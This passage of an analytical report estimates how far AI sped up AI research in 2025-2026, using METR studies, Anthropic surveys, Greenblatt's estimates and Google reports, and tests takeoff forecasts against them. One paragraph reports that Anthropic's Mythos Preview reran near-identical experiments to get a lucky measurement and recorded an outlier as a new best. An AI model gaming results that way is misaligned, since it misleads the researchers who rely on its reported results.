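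If such 10x tasks make up a fifth of the work, measured by the time it would take without AI, and AI speeds up the rest by 1.2x, coding as a whole goes roughly 1.5x as fast. A 3x speedup would require about two thirds of the work to be 10x tasks, but METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers were missing from the experiment. The experiment is therefore compatible with a 1.5x coding speedup in late 2025 but hard to reconcile with 3x. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, it found a speedup of only about 20%.

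### What people say about their own work

Surveys cover newer AI models and give much higher figures.

| Survey | Respondents | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Staff among the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent | 1.25x (median) |
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 16 staff | 2.5x (mean) |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 130 staff | 4x (geometric mean) |
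| METR (February to April 2026) | 349 technical workers | 3x for speed, 1.4x to 2x for value (medians) |

The rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months is uncertain because the three Anthropic surveys had different respondents and averaged their answers in different ways. AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speedup, but argues that the growth is real unless the overestimate has also grown. The size of the overestimate could easily have changed, since the respondents did.

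METR (2026) separated speed from value in its own survey. It defined speed as how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value as how much more useful work people produce with it. The two differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, and that nobody would have bothered to build without AI. This counts as a large gain in speed but adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The value figure is closer to the input that takeoff models require.

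Even the value answers are probably too high. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions about value. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

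Greenblatt gave a lower estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He asks how much faster a company's staff would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. In April 2026 his best guess was about 1.55x for all research labour and 1.75x for research engineering alone. By August he had given the AI Futures Project a private estimate of 1.7x for research labour.

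Greenblatt calls his figures low-confidence guesses, but he defines them clearly. Anthropic's 4x lacks a clear definition because the company published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it. He suspects that well-informed Anthropic staff would put the speedup, on his definition, nearer to 1.5x than 4x. If he came to believe the 4x, he would shorten his median estimate of the time until an automated coder (AC) exists from four years to 1.3 years.

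### Why 4x on coding changes overall progress so little

Engineers could accurately report a 4x speedup in coding while their company's models improved only 1.2x as fast as they would have without AI. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half 4x as fast. Their work overall is then 1.6x as fast, close to Greenblatt's estimate for research labour. Because faster researchers still share the same chips, Greenblatt raises the labour speedup to the power 0.55, which gives 1.3x for software progress. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so overall AI progress is 1.2x as fast.

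If the 4x applied to all research labour, the same steps would give about 2.15x for software progress and 1.75x overall. Anthropic converted the figure much more cautiously in its system card for Mythos Preview, putting the overall speedup below 2x and estimating that 2x would require roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x. If software and compute contribute equally to progress, this implies a labour exponent of about 0.3, the same as Forethought's median. The surveyed 4x would then speed up software progress by 1.5x and overall progress by a little under 1.3x.

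Greenblatt is "very skeptical" that doubling overall progress would take a 40x speedup in labour. His own formula gives about 5.3x, and he understands that the AI Futures Model would give about 8x. Anthropic may have meant only that its survey measures impressions and that the answers would have to reach 40x before it believed that progress had doubled. If it meant the figure literally, it is making decisions with a takeoff model very different from the published ones.

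AI is also much better at coding than at the rest of research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Greenblatt's early 2026 tests of AI agents on large software engineering projects and a hard AI research task. On the software projects, the agents worked mostly alone and did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On the research task, they made about as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small tweaks.

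Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can write tests for ordinary software and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. Much AI research can't be checked so easily, because it takes an expensive experiment or good judgement to tell whether an idea works. He finds that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

Anthropic gives an example of weak judgement in Mythos Preview. After speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of the same code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best. Measuring productivity by the number of experiments would count these repeats as extra output.

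### What the companies report about progress as a whole

In the same system card, Anthropic examined whether AI was already speeding up its overall progress by tracking its models' scores on a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic set the dividing line between the earlier and later periods.

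Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to human research. It interviewed the people behind them to confirm that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly, but it kept the details secret, so only a few outside reviewers could check. Staff also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it.

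Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that any AI help in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier models, so the faster trend was not evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt replies that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one.

The system card dates from April. Seven months later, METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress to 1.7x. In September, OpenAI expected its overall progress to lag behind its output of code and experiments.

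Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

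The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new Google code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. If AI research consisted only of writing code, 75% would imply a 4x speedup by Amdahl's law. Engineers working with AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Neither gain had produced a speedup in overall progress that Google considered significant.

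In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs without people.

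The two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu gave no multiple, and a speedup of 1.2x could be a major factor in a company's gains yet too small to count as significant in a safety assessment. He also credited AI with a faster launch schedule, and Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. But these versions offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their close timing is poor evidence that the underlying technology was improving faster. The October report is better evidence because it addresses the question directly, though the speedup could have changed in the weeks after it appeared.

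### Why a faster trend does not show that AI caused it

The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to a September 2026 data insight from Epoch AI. In its brief of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above the earlier trend and beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of growth at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied this score a week later. In August the AI Futures Project had used 161 as the current score, so the best score rose by 13 points, nearly a year's growth at the usual rate, in about three months. This exaggerates the acceleration if the model behind the August score was already several months old.

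Other inputs grew too. Suppose that software and compute each contribute 7 of the usual 14 points, and that training compute normally triples in a year. If training compute grew sixfold instead, it would contribute about 11 points, bringing the total to about 18, or 1.3x the usual rate of progress with no help from AI. Early in 2026, Greenblatt expected faster progress than in 2025, partly because he expected a large increase in training compute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported.

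METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause at Anthropic, but compute for experiments, new hires and human discoveries remain possible causes alongside AI. Separating these causes requires establishing what a company's researchers would have achieved without AI, which an index of finished models doesn't show.

Benchmarks add further uncertainty. Anthropic found that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score, and that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have actually automated research.

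Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI has not caused a speedup. This inference could be wrong, because AI's help may only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. DeepMind's steady internal index therefore shows that progress there was not accelerating, but AI might still have kept it from slowing down.

### Testing the models against the evidence

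Four of the takeoff models contain a figure for 2026 that these estimates can test, at least roughly.

| Model | What goes faster | The model's figure | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario | Software progress | 1.5x in early 2026 | 1.3x in April, from Greenblatt's labour estimate |
| Davidson's model with newer inputs | AI research | 1.3x at the end of 2026 | 2.4x in November, from METR's estimate for Anthropic |
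| Kwa's model | Research labour, counted as extra workers | 1.3x to 2x in January 2026 | 2.4x in April, from Greenblatt's labour estimate |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | Coding | 2x in August 2026 | 1.75x (Greenblatt) to 4x (Anthropic's staff), both in April |

The third row uses the AI Futures Model's rule that making everyone 1.55x as fast is worth as much as having 2.4 times as many people. On these figures, AI 2027's forecast was somewhat early, while Davidson's and Kwa's models started too low. The gap for Kwa's model is small enough that the three months between the two dates and the conversion could explain it. The gap for Davidson's model depends on whether METR's estimate is right.

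The AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario in August and found that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. AI's effect on software research, which it estimated separately for public and internal models, lagged furthest behind the predictions.

The scenario begins in April 2025. At 75% of its pace, a 1.5x speedup in software progress would arrive in spring or early summer 2026 instead of at the start of the year, and 3x would arrive in August 2027 instead of January. The first date fits Greenblatt's estimates fairly well. METR's November figure does not fit this pace, because by then the company would only have reached the point the scenario describes for June 2026, well before 3x.

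Other parts of the scenario had mixed results. The forecasters judged its account of coding automation in early 2026 to be very accurate. But they found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. Their largest numerical error was overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI.

The surveys also suggest how quickly uplift is growing. Respondents to the METR survey recalled that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and put the figure at 2 a year later. The AI Futures forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, which rose from 0.3 to 1 over that year, doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo assumes a doubling time of five months, and Anthropic's surveys imply three and a half. METR's respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 months. If they are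 right, the fast growth since 2025 was temporary, and forecasts that extend it will predict speedups too early.

Greenblatt's April figures imply that AI was adding about 20% to the pace of overall progress, while METR's November estimate for Anthropic implies 70%. For both to be right, AI's contribution must have more than tripled in seven months, roughly as fast as Anthropic's surveys suggest. The difference in methods could also explain some of the gap. Greenblatt starts from how much faster people work, so his estimate may be too low if AI systems find improvements nobody would have looked for. METR starts from the company's total acceleration, so its estimate may be too high if some of the gains had other causes, such as the extra experiment compute that Tadepalli suspects.
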